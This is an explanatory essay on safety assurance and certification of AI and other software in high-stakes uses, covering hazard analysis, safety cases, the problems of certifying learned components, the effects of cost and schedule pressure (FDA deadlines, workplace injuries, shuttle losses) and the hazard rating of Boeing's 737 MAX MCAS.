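# Safety assurance and certification of AI in high-stakes uses under cost and schedule pressure

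## What assurance and certification are, and why AI strains them

Safety assurance means producing justified confidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Certification is a formal statement that a system meets set requirements. An authority, an accredited body or, in some industries, the maker itself may issue it. Engineers developed both practices for aircraft, nuclear plants, railways and medical devices, and now apply them to software that learns from data, such as programs that steer cars or read medical scans. The work takes time and money, and there is usually pressure to deliver the product.

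In its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) defines assurance as every activity and document that helps to give "sufficient justification that the risks are acceptable". Certification comes later and draws on that material. At NASA, certification is an audit in which engineers give the evidence from their tests and analyses to a certifying authority, which then clears the design for flight. NASA certifies each design once, however many units it builds, which suits hardware better than software that changes every month.

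### Hazard, risk and "safe enough"

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for drafting international standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. The probability depends on how often people are exposed to the hazard, how often the hazardous event occurs, and the chances of avoiding or limiting the harm.

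Suppose a hospital buys software that reads the complaint, age and vital signs of each new emergency patient and suggests an urgency level from 1 (most urgent) to 5. One hazard is that it ranks critically ill patients as less urgent than they are. If the department sees 40,000 patients a year, 2% of them are critically ill, and the software makes this error with 5% of those, it misranks 40 critically ill patients a year. If nurses notice and correct half of the errors, the other 20 patients wait longer than they should.

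The hazard exists even without software. *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2025) examines 5,929 patients with one of three dangerous conditions in 21 Californian emergency departments, where nurses assign each patient one of five priority levels. It estimates that 36.7% of these patients received too low a priority. Among patients with a torn aorta, those ranked too low waited 8.9 minutes longer for a doctor to order a scan. Among patients with a major heart attack, the wrong level changed the time to the first heart tracing by less than a minute, probably because nurses there follow a standing protocol to record one within minutes, whatever the level.

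Safety engineers call that protocol a guard because it limits the harm after the error has happened. ISO/IEC ranks a safer design first, guards second and information for users last, since users may not follow instructions. A warning in the triage software's manual would therefore be the weakest of the available protections.

Acceptable risk, which ISO/IEC also calls "tolerable" risk, is the level of risk that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. It depends partly on cost and technical feasibility, and it needs review when improvements become affordable. Safety is freedom from risk that is not tolerable, so a safe system can still carry some risk. Calling a system safe therefore always involves a value judgement, which test results cannot supply. For example, Ashour, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine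 Learning*, modelled AI-assisted triage and projected 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses per 10,000 emergency visits, but 45 to 120 more false alarms. Someone has to decide whether fewer missed illnesses justify the additional false alarms in a crowded department.

### Verification, validation and the people responsible

Engineers distinguish verification, which is checking that a product was built as specified, from validation, which is checking that it is the right product for its use. For the triage software, verification might show that it assigns level 1 or 2 to the required share of critically ill patients in a set of old records. Validation would have to show that when tired nurses use it on a Saturday night, patients get the right care sooner.

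The evidence that AI triage models perform well on patient records is much stronger than the evidence that they benefit patients. Ashour and colleagues pooled four studies of adult patients and found an area under the curve of 0.874, meaning the models ranked a patient who later deteriorated above one who did not about 87% of the time. The reviewers did not take this as proof that the models were ready for routine use, because ranking patients well does not show that the models lead to good decisions at a chosen cut-off or improve outcomes.

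The weak point is often the gap between the real need and the written specification. The software engineer Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, recalls a chemical plant that had just moved its operators into a central control room that displayed data from the whole site. Managers got less control than they had expected, because experienced operators had been catching problems early by a smell or a change of sound as they walked through the plant, and nobody had written that down as a requirement.

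Several parties share responsibility. The developer builds the system and is the first to analyse its risks. The deployer, here the hospital, uses the system and is responsible for staffing, training and local conditions. An independent assessor with no stake in the sale checks the evidence, a regulator sets the requirements and can refuse or withdraw permission, and an investigator looks for causes after something has gone wrong. In England's health service, developers follow a standard called DCB0129 and deployers follow DCB0160, according to NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards*. Both must assess the risks, and the deployer checks the developer's compliance before using the product. The developers' standard dates from 2018, and NHS England's *Clinical risk management* (2018) page invited comments on improving both standards until 11 September 2026.

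This list does not include the software. The FAA holds the designer and maintainer accountable unless the law places the duty elsewhere, and it avoids calling an AI system a "copilot" because the word makes it unclear who is responsible.

### From hazard analysis to investigation

The work begins with hazard analysis, in which engineers systematically look for ways the system could cause harm and rate how severe and likely each is. They use the results to set safety requirements. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example of a satellite that detects wildfires with a neural network. The two hazards are that the emergency services miss a fire or drive to one that does not exist. Based on these hazards, the engineers required the system to locate a fire to within 200 metres, alert the services within three hours of its start, recognise 95%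 of the active fires in the images, and raise no more false alarms than the existing service, which averages 52 a month.

Test evidence shows how far the system meets such requirements. The triage developer would run the software on records kept out of training, feed it incomplete entries, and run it alongside the nurses for some weeks without showing them its output. The results go into a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. A reviewer can challenge the claim that the software is "acceptably safe for adults at this hospital, with a trained nurse confirming every level". A defeater is a stated reason to doubt such a claim, which might be that all the test records came from another city.

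If the law requires outside approval, that comes next. An authority may have to approve the design before the maker can sell the product (type approval), or the maker may certify its own product and face checks afterwards (self-certification). The decision to release the product is separate, because even an approved product can be released at a bad time, such as before enough staff are trained.

Once the system is in use, the developer and the hospital monitor it. They count how often nurses overrule the software, and they record near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. NHS England tells developers to plan this monitoring in advance and to keep managing risk until the system is decommissioned. If a patient dies in the waiting room, investigators reconstruct what the software suggested, what the nurse saw and why the earlier steps did not stop the error. The developer should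 then revisit the hazard analysis in light of their findings.

### Rules that prescribe and rules that set a goal

Regulators can write safety requirements as prescriptive rules or as goals. *The Practicalities of Goal-Based Safety Regulation* (Penny, Eaton and colleagues, 2001) illustrates the difference with a cliff edge. A prescriptive rule would require the owner to install a one-metre rail at the edge, while a goal-based rule would require the owner to prevent people from falling over, choose how to do so, and show that the chosen means work.

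Penny and colleagues were drafting goal-based rules for British air traffic software when they wrote, and they argue as advocates of that approach. They point out that under prescriptive rules a company meets its legal duty by carrying out the listed actions, so after an accident the blame falls on the rule and its drafters. Because prescriptive rules are also based on past experience, they fit new designs badly and may eventually keep companies from following current best practice. Goal-based rules instead require evidence of safety, and a company with a safe system but no convincing argument for it would fail. Among other things, Penny and colleagues wanted developers to trace every safety requirement into the software and to draw all their evidence from one known version of it, and machine learning complicates both requirements.

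Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, as part of a move towards goal-based regulation. Offshore oil followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017.

The boundary between prescriptive and goal-based regulation is less sharp than the cliff example suggests. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has argued that requiring a safety case is itself prescriptive. Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, grants this only "in a narrow, academic sense", because the company chooses the arguments and the regulator scrutinises them. There is also no good evidence on which approach prevents more accidents. Rae and McDermid (2012), in *Goal-Based Safety Standards*, looked for an empirical basis for preferring one and reached no definitive conclusion. Habli and colleagues, who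 favour safety cases, concede that industries adopt them because they look sensible and not because anyone has proved their worth.

Regulating AI by setting goals is attractive largely because nobody yet knows which design features a rule should prescribe. But a regulator that sets goals needs staff who can judge unfamiliar arguments, and the FAA admits that its experience with conventional aviation is not enough for this.

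### Why learned components are hard to certify

If the triage software is conventional, an assessor can find the line of code that assigns level 2 when blood oxygen falls below a set value, the requirement behind that line and the test that exercises it. DO-178C, the main standard for aviation software, relies on such links in both directions. A neural network has no such line because its behaviour depends on thousands or billions of numerical weights, which training has adjusted to fit examples. According to the FAA, the designer cannot trace those weights to any higher requirement. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) cites an earlier European aviation report, CoDANN II, for the similar point that the link between requirements and implementation has become "statistical rather than deterministic".

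*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* adds that identical inputs may produce different outputs, which is true of chatbots that pick their words partly at random but not of machine learning in general. The FAA classes a network frozen before use as a fixed, deterministic algorithm. An assessor may still have nothing to trace in such a network, even though it can give the same output for the same input every time.

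The link breaks because the specification is missing. If doctors could define "critically ill" completely enough to program it, the developer would hardly need machine learning. *SoK* (2026), a study of the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, describes evaluators testing each claim on a list. A learned function comes with no such list, and the study leaves open what a requirement for a classifier should state. A statistical target, like the 95% for wildfires, is a partial answer because it doesn't specify which fires make up the other 5%.

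The developer has training data instead of a specification, and any errors in the data carry over. A model trained to copy the nurses in the Californian departments would learn to under-rank some of the same patients. Relabelling the records is also difficult. When Sax and colleagues checked their automatic labels by hand, they agreed with more than 95% of the "undertriaged" and "correct" ones but with fewer than half of the "overtriaged" ones, which they dropped. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that developers who lack reliable right answers commonly argue that the AI is no worse than the system it replaces, which often was never certified.

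Failures are also harder to predict and repair. In a failure mode and effects analysis, a standard technique, engineers list the ways each part can fail and trace the consequences. The FAA warns that the anomalous behaviour of a learned component may not be "identifiable" in advance, and suggests extensive stress testing instead. When a conventional program fails, an engineer can often correct the faulty line and retest what depends on it. Engineers usually fix a neural network by training it further, which can change weights throughout the network and make it fail on cases it used to get right.

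This makes every update a problem for assurance. The FAA expects fresh assurance of each new version of a frozen network, so the speed of that work limits the speed of updates. Nobody can qualify each version of a system that keeps learning in service, and the agency treats assurance of such systems as a research problem. A hospital may not control when its system changes. Lee and colleagues point to applications built on another company's model, which that company can change without notice. The hospital then has evidence about a system it no longer runs. Conventional software has a milder form of the same weakness. In July 2024 the security firm CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration file that disrupted 8.5 million Windows machines. According to Shaw's paraphrase of the firm's first analysis, CrowdStrike had validated the code in February and released only data on the night of the failure.

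Finally, a learned component can perform well on average but badly in conditions that matter. Its operating domain is the set of conditions, such as places, weather or patients, for which its makers designed it and an authority approved it. Suppose the triage software misses 2% of critical illness among 9,500 critically ill adults in a test, and 20% among 500 critically ill children. The overall miss rate of 2.9% looks respectable, but the 20% rate would be disastrous in a children's hospital. Ashour and colleagues found only two paediatric studies to review.

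One remedy, proposed in *CUBICS* (2026), is to keep a separate reliability estimate for each situation, such as driving in heavy rain, and to use successes and failures in the field to update only the estimates for situations in which they may have occurred. The method assumes that the failure rate within a situation stays roughly constant. It also requires someone to have thought of the situation beforehand, which is why Habli and colleagues want a safety case to cover behaviour both inside and outside the defined operating context.

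Older software did not come with proofs. Shaw observes that engineers have mostly worked until the result was good enough, and Lee and colleagues accept that traditional safety cases already dealt with probabilities, human error and gradual drift. They say the uncertainty now comes to light later, because developers discover much of what a model can do only after training it. The FAA accordingly keeps the old methods for the chip, the surrounding code and the rating of severity, and wants experience with learned components in low-risk uses before anyone relies on them in airliners. EASA (2026), its European counterpart, was still presenting its approach to trustworthy AI as a proposal when it briefed Asian and Pacific regulators in September.

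## How cost and schedule pressure changes safety decisions

Production pressure is pressure on the people who make safety decisions to deliver sooner, more cheaply or in greater volume. It works mainly because the losses from a delay are more immediate and certain than those from an accident. If a company postpones a release by a month to repeat a test, it loses a month of revenue, and everyone at the company knows how much that is. If it skips the test, there will probably be no accident. If there is one, it may happen years later, under different managers, and much of the harm will fall on passengers, patients or bystanders.

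### The firm's calculation

A firm that considers only its own money gains by skipping a check when:

**cost per day of delay × days saved > added accident probability × loss the firm itself bears**

In a hypothetical case, a safety check takes 30 days, and each day of delay costs the firm $2 million. Skipping the check raises the probability of a serious accident by 3 percentage points. The accident would cost society $5 billion, of which the firm would bear $1 billion. Skipping the check therefore saves the firm $60 million and adds $30 million to its expected losses, for an expected gain of $30 million. The added expected accident loss to society, including the firm's share, is $150 million.

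With these figures, the check pays for the firm only if it removes more than 6 percentage points of risk. It is worth doing for society if it removes more than 1.2 points, or even less if rivals pick up the sales that the firm loses by waiting. Between the two thresholds, even a well-informed firm that calculates correctly will skip a check that everyone else would want. Competition widens the gap by raising the cost of each day of delay, as it did for Boeing when Airbus was already selling a rival to what became the 737 MAX.

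The calculation treats the added probability as known, although the check is often meant to measure it. The firm can get the cost of delay from its accounts, but someone has to estimate the risk. If a manager in a hurry puts the added risk at half a percentage point instead of 3, the calculated expected loss falls to $5 million and the check looks like a waste of time. Firms are slow to learn of this mistake from experience. A firm that skipped the check on ten products, adding 3 percentage points of risk each time, would still have a 74% chance of seeing no extra accident, and its managers might reasonably conclude that they had never needed the check.

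### Drift towards the boundary

*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes organisations drifting towards unsafe work through a long series of small adjustments, seldom through a single choice. Rasmussen pictures work as movement within three boundaries, beyond which the company fails economically, the workload becomes unacceptable, or the work is no longer safe. People constantly vary how they do their jobs, which he compares to the random motion of gas molecules. Managers' push for efficiency and people's own search for less effort both move the work towards the safety boundary. Safety campaigns push the other way, but only while someone keeps them up.

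Backup safeguards make this drift hard to see. If a system has several layers of protection, someone can breach one without any visible effect. Whether that shortcut is dangerous depends on what other departments have done to the remaining layers. Rasmussen illustrates this with the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. His diagram of the causes includes equipment added at the shipyard, overloaded trucks, excess passengers, time pressure from operations managers and a changed docking procedure. Each department was trying to be cost-effective, and none could see how its decisions combined with the others'. Similarly, the triage software's developer might tolerate a higher error rate because nurses confirm every level, while the hospital cuts nursing hours because the software now does the ranking.

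Rasmussen explains how behaviour moves towards the boundary, but people's idea of where the boundary lies can also move. Diane Vaughan, a sociologist who worked for the board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, calls this the normalisation of deviance in a chapter of a history published by NASA (2006). Before the Challenger accident of 1986, engineers kept finding erosion on the O-rings (the seals in the booster rockets' joints), which the design specifications did not allow. The specifications also did not allow insulating foam to hit the orbiter, but pieces kept hitting it before the Columbia accident of 2003.

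When engineers first found O-ring erosion, they examined the damage, calculated that the design could tolerate more, and accepted it. That decision set the precedent for the next one. Flights with damage were often followed by flights with little or none, so the engineers believed they had fixed the problem. Later, damage became so regular that it seemed the shuttle was behaving as predicted. NASA downgraded the problem in its official risk categories. Each safe landing was evidence for the decision, but weaker evidence than people thought. Challenger was lost after 24 successful shuttle launches, and a vehicle with a 1 in 25 chance of failing on each flight has a 38% chance of completing its first 24 safely.

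Vaughan notes that NASA always stopped flying to fix a problem that it recognised as a clear threat, such as a cracked fuel duct to the main engine. But the schedule and budget left no time or money for a thorough hazard analysis of ambiguous problems that the shuttle seemed to be surviving. On the evening before the Challenger launch, engineers who were worried about the cold recommended waiting. Managers asked them to prove that flying was unsafe, although engineers normally had to prove that it was safe. A new temperature limit would also have put the schedule of all launches at risk. In her book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan concludes that the launch was a mistake and not misconduct. If she is right, the managers had come to believe that the risk was small, and were not knowingly trading lives for time in the way that the firm in the example trades lives for money.

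Both accounts are easier to apply in hindsight. Rasmussen drew on inquiries into disasters such as Bhopal and Chernobyl, and Vaughan on two lost shuttles. Neither had a comparison group of organisations that drifted in the same way without an accident, because inquiries are held only after accidents. Rasmussen himself observes that people practically never follow rules to the letter, which is why civil servants can strike by doing so. An investigator will therefore find a broken rule after any accident, and one looking for accepted anomalies will probably find those too. Vaughan warns against the "luxuries of retrospection" and points out that many parts of the shuttle showed anomalies on every mission. Someone applying her theory in 1985 would have had a long list of tolerated deviations and little indication of which one would destroy the vehicle. The theories are good reasons to re-examine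 any recurring departure from specification, but they do not establish how much harm pressure causes, which requires comparing organisations under more and less pressure.

### Injuries at firms under financial pressure

Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, compared workplace injuries at two groups of large US companies. The first group hit stock analysts' profit forecasts or beat them by no more than two cents a share, and the second missed the forecasts or beat them comfortably. A company in the first group has quite possibly strained to get there, because missing a forecast can be expensive. In *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the two researchers recall that eBay's share price fell 22% when the company missed a forecast by one cent.

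The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration collected the injury data from individual workplaces between 2002 and 2011. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*, the sample covered 868 companies and more than 35,000 yearly workplace records. The median workplace had 4.24 injuries per 100 employees at companies that just met the forecast and 3.69 at the others. With statistical controls, the difference was between 5% and 15%, and Caskey and Ozel put it at roughly 12%.

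The effect was weaker where injuries cost the employer more, as the inequality predicts. Among the companies under pressure, injury rates were 4.8% lower in states with high workers' compensation premiums and more than 6% lower where unions were strong. They were also lower at companies that depended on government contracts, since public buyers often exclude bidders with poor safety records.

Caskey and Ozel could not observe pressure directly, and their comparison group included companies that strained to meet the forecast and missed it, which probably hides part of the effect. Companies that just meet forecasts may also differ from the rest in ways the controls did not capture. No company reports its safety spending separately, so the researchers used cuts in general discretionary spending as a stand-in. They found more injuries where output per worker rose, but 10% more output went with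 only about 1% more injuries. The injuries they studied were also frequent enough to count, and such data would not reveal a design flaw that causes one disaster in twenty years.

Studies using other measures of pressure have found similar patterns. UCLA Anderson Review cites Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), who linked higher injury rates to tight cash flow and rising debt, and Qian and colleagues (2023), who found injury rates 10% higher at companies attacked by short sellers, investors who bet on a falling share price. Thomas and colleagues (2022) found that US companies close to their profit forecasts released 15% more toxic substances. Pollution is closer to the invented example than workplace injuries are, because most of the people it harms have no contract with the company and no union to bargain for them.

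Analysts may also protect workers, even though their forecasts create the pressure. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, a study in *Management Science*, finds that companies followed by more analysts have lower injury rates and that their managers are more likely to discuss safety on calls with investors. The link is stronger where internal governance is weak or few workers belong to a union, so analysts may be making up for missing oversight. Analysts based near a workplace also seem to matter more than distant ones, which would be hard to explain if analysts simply preferred to follow well-run companies.

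An observer's effect on safety depends on what they are there to look for. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020), also cited by UCLA Anderson Review, found that workplaces within easy travelling distance of headquarters normally had fewer violations, but had more when the company was under pressure to meet its forecast. Visitors from headquarters can pass that pressure on to the workplace.

### Drug approvals close to a deadline

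Schedule pressure also affects the regulators who are supposed to resist it. In 1992 Congress allowed the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to charge drug companies fees, and in return the agency accepted deadlines for its reviews. By 2008 it was promising a decision on 90% of new drugs within ten months, or six for priority drugs. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) describes incentives for the agency that closely resemble the firm's. Anyone can see a missed deadline, and the agency quickly and surely loses funding for it, whereas the damage to its reputation from a poor decision is uncertain and slow to appear.

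The deadlines changed the timing of approvals. With them in place, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month the rate had fallen almost twelvefold. Approvals had no such peak before the deadlines. When Congress shortened the limit for standard drugs from twelve months to ten, approvals began to cluster in the tenth month.

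Whether the hurry to meet FDA approval deadlines made drugs less safe is disputed. *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, from KFF Health News, describes a study of 313 drugs that the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues published in March 2008. The FDA had approved 97 of the drugs within two months of the deadline. Of those, 14% later left the market for safety reasons or received a prominent "black box" safety warning on the label, compared with 3% of the others.

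The FDA replied that it could not reproduce the numbers. One of its deputy directors said that the vast majority of new drugs gain approval at or just before the deadline, Fierce Pharma reported in *On-deadline drug data disputed*. That is hard to reconcile with 97 out of 313, and the two sides were using different approval dates. In July Carpenter published corrected figures showing severe problems with 15% of 88 drugs approved near the deadline and 5% of 226 others. He admitted leaving out four or five warnings and said that the FDA had missed "a whole bunch", according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. The corrected percentages amount to about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, so reclassifying a few drugs changes the result noticeably.

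In 2012, Carpenter and colleagues published a study of 337 drugs that adjusted for the disease, the drug's novelty and the company's experience. Drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a new black box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli countered that the dataset contained clear errors and the analysis omitted obvious confounding factors. After correcting both, they found the relationship "neither robust nor statistically significant". Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so neither side was neutral.

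In a later study of 222 drugs approved between 2001 and 2010, a separate team, Nicholas Downing and colleagues, also found that approval near the deadline was significantly associated with later safety events (summarised in Brennan, 2017, *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*). Safety events in this study included FDA safety announcements as well as warnings and withdrawals.

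Some association therefore seems likely, but it does not show that more time would have helped. Drugs that are hard to judge may take reviewers until the deadline and also have safety problems later. Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, found that most of the easily quantified information in an FDA review did not predict later problems. If the warning signs are not in the file, two more months of reading will not reveal them. But Carpenter and colleagues think the lost time matters in the final weeks, when the agency settles the label and the plan for managing risks.

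Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, compared drug approvals by calendar month instead of by official deadline. Across the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, regulators issued 18.6% of their approvals in December, more than twice the average for other months. No rule required this, and the FDA's reporting year ends in September. The researchers believe that reviewers want to finish pending work before the new year. In the US and European data, drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports of adverse effects than comparable drugs approved in other months.

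The drugs themselves are a less likely explanation for this difference. December approvals were no more novel than others. US drugs whose submission dates implied a December deadline had no more reported problems than the rest, so companies apparently were not timing weak applications for a busy month. The main weakness is that reports are a rough measure of harm, even after the researchers adjusted for US market size because popular drugs generate more reports. The result held after that adjustment.

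The estimate of the death toll is much less reliable. The researchers multiplied 77 drugs approved each December by 240 extra reports per drug, took 7.6% of those reports to be deaths, and got about 1,400 deaths a year, or up to 9,000 under other assumptions. The calculation assumes that the drug caused every reported death and that a more careful review would have prevented it.

### When delay does harm

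Delay can also kill people. The average FDA review shrank from 33 months to 19 between 1991 and 2001, and counts of safety problems leave out the patients who received an effective drug 14 months sooner. Carpenter and colleagues accept that deadlines may do more good than harm overall. Cohen and colleagues also concede that if regulators are generally too cautious, a rushed review might leave the public better off even with more adverse effects, but they cannot settle the question with their data. The same argument applies to any automated system that is safer than what it replaces, such as a human driver or an overworked nurse.

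For the triage software, the case for releasing early depends on how likely a hidden fault is and how much harm it would do before anyone noticed. If the software reduced missed critical illnesses as much as Ashour and colleagues projected, a 30-day delay at the hospital with 40,000 visits a year would mean roughly 4 to 12 missed illnesses that the software would have caught. Suppose the extra month is for a check that might reveal a hidden fault that would otherwise cause 200 additional misses before anyone noticed. The check is worth the delay if the chance of such a fault is above about 2% on the low projection, or 6% on the high one. If the hospital could spot the fault within days and switch the software off, far fewer patients would be at risk and the case for releasing early would be much stronger.

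The benefit in this calculation is a projection, and the check may be the test of whether it holds in a real hospital. The argument that delay causes deaths is strongest when there is already good evidence of the benefit and the remaining check concerns something minor.

It is also an argument for faster review of the systems that people most need, but production pressure does not depend on how much people need a system. The firm in the invented example would skip its check to save $2 million a day whether its product saved lives or merely sold well. Cohen and colleagues point out that even an overcautious regulator would have no reason to relax its standards only for the drugs that happen to reach the end of the queue in December. They suggest holding year-end approvals for one more evaluation in early January, which would delay a useful drug by a few weeks.

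## Hazard analysis and the Boeing 737 MAX

The severity ratings in a hazard analysis determine how much work is required afterwards. If engineers rate a hazard one step too low, the company saves time and money at every later stage, and the error is hard to notice. Boeing's 737 MAX, which crashed twice within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, shows how this can happen. In both crashes, software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false sensor reading. MCAS followed rules written by engineers and used no machine learning.

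### How severity ratings work

Engineers begin by listing what the aircraft and its systems must do, such as braking on the runway or keeping the nose at the right angle. For each function, they ask what would happen if it stopped working, worked wrongly or started when it should not, and rate the severity of the consequences. In aviation this step is called a functional hazard assessment. The usual severity scale has four levels, each with a limit on how often the failure may occur.

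| Rating | Typical effect | Usual limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Less control or redundancy, or clearly more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, with serious injury or death for a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

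The rating then shapes the design. Suppose a sensor gives a false reading once in 100,000 flight hours. One sensor is just good enough for a function whose failure would be major. If the failure would be catastrophic, one sensor fails 10,000 times too often. Designers are also not supposed to let a single fault cause a catastrophe, however rare the fault is. With two independent sensors, the function can switch itself off when they disagree. It then misbehaves only if both are wrong at once, which happens about once in 10 billion hours at the same failure rate. The second sensor helps less if the same ice or bad repair can affect both.

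Engineers check the design with failure mode and effects analysis, which traces the effects of a broken part, and fault tree analysis, which works back from a dangerous event to the combinations of faults that could cause it. A higher rating also means more testing and more attention from the regulator's own engineers.

A fault's severity rating often depends on an assumption about how people will respond. A fault may be major if the pilot corrects it within four seconds but catastrophic if the correction takes ten.

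### Looking for unsafe control actions

Accidents can also happen when every part works as designed. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is meant to find these hazards as well as those caused by broken parts. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent and draw a diagram of who or what controls each process and what feedback each controller gets. For every control action, they ask whether it could be dangerous to omit it, take it at all, take it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. They then look for reasons a controller might do any of these things, such as having false information about the state of the system.

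MCAS's main control action was to push the nose down. This is dangerous when the nose is not too high, and more so when the software repeats it after the pilot has reversed it. Both could happen without a programming error, because the code could follow its rules correctly on a false reading. Pilots are controllers too, so analysts would also ask how a crew that had not been told about MCAS would interpret what was happening.

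Analysts can ask the same questions about a learned component without knowing what each weight in the network does. With the triage software from the earlier example, it would be dangerous to give a critically ill patient a low priority, to give no priority because the record is incomplete, or to leave the priority unchanged while the patient gets worse. Analysts would ask which inputs might lead the model to do these things, whether the training data included such patients, how a nurse would know that a patient falls outside the operating domain, and what nurses take the suggested level to mean. Testing is still needed to find the inputs that trigger the unsafe outputs, and STPA does not produce a probability to compare with the limits in the table.

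A perceptive STPA of MCAS is also easy to write in hindsight. One of Boeing's test pilots ran into the hazard in 2012, so the company did not need a new method to discover it.

### From the A320neo to MCAS

Much of what the public knows about Boeing's internal decisions comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote it in an accusatory tone. It draws on about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen interviews. The documents it cites are stronger evidence than its conclusions about motives.

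In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, whose new engines were expected to improve fuel efficiency by up to 15%. Boeing was planning a completely new aircraft at the time. In spring 2011 American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than a decade, told Boeing's chief executive that it was about to order hundreds of Airbus jets. Boeing then decided to put new engines on the existing 737. An industry analyst estimated that this would cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new aircraft.

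The 737, which dates from 1967, sits too low for the MAX's larger engines to hang in the old position, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher up. This changed the aerodynamics, and when the nose was already high, engine thrust could push it higher. If the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, gets too large, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls. In one manoeuvre that the FAA requires for certification, pilots also felt the control column slacken when it should have resisted smoothly. Boeing considered adding small metal vanes to the wings, found that they did not solve the problem, and turned to software.

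MCAS worked only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted. If the angle of attack passed a threshold, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, an adjustable surface at the tail, to push the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse this with switches on the control wheel, but if the measured angle was still too high five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again. The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but MCAS used only one at a time.

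Boeing originally intended MCAS for higher speeds. In March 2016 the programme's leaders approved a redesign that extended it to low speeds and gave it more power to move the stabiliser. One of them, chief project engineer Michael Teal, later told the committee's staff that he had not known that MCAS relied on a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had found an unintended activation to be catastrophic. He had relied on the programme's engineers, none of whom formally reported to him.

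### The hazard rating and the pilots

Boeing rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major". In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, reviewed the reasoning behind this rating. Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the problem, counter it with the normal controls, relieve the extra force on the column at once, and follow a memorised procedure if the stabiliser kept moving. FAA guidance allowed these assumptions, and Boeing used them for all its models.

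Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would have, but it did not simulate the faulty angle-of-attack sensor that could set MCAS off. On the flights that crashed, the false sensor reading also made the captain's control column shake to warn of a stall and caused the instruments to show conflicting speeds and altitudes. The airline crews therefore had to work out which of several alarms mattered, which the test pilots had not had to do.

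In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unintended MCAS activation in a simulator and described the result as "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing's engineers recorded the finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. One slow response does not show how most crews would react, but there is little reason to expect airline pilots to be faster than a test pilot. The result was a defeater for the claim that pilots would respond in time. Boeing could have run more tests with realistic alarms or designed MCAS as if its failure were catastrophic, which would have made relying on a single sensor very hard to justify.

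The NTSB and the House committee seem to disagree on whether Boeing reconsidered the rating after the 2016 redesign. The NTSB reported that pilots re-evaluated the hazards in a simulator and the rating stayed the same. The House committee found that Boeing had not reassessed the system or redone its analyses of single and multiple failures, and Boeing acknowledged the missing failure analyses to the FAA in December 2018. The most likely explanation is that Boeing rechecked whether pilots could handle a moving stabiliser, but not which faults could make it move or what else those faults would do.

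Some employees asked the right questions about MCAS. In 2015 one asked whether it was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. After a test flight in June 2016, an engineer asked whether its repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague replied, "I don't think this is safety", but added that a pilot who fought MCAS could over time end up with the stabiliser far out of position.

This is close to what happened on Lion Air flight 610 on 29 October 2018. The left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the crew lost control. Another crew had met the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. They survived because a third pilot in the cockpit recognised the problem and told them to cut power to the stabiliser motor. Their captain did not mention this in the maintenance log, so the next crew did not know about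 it.

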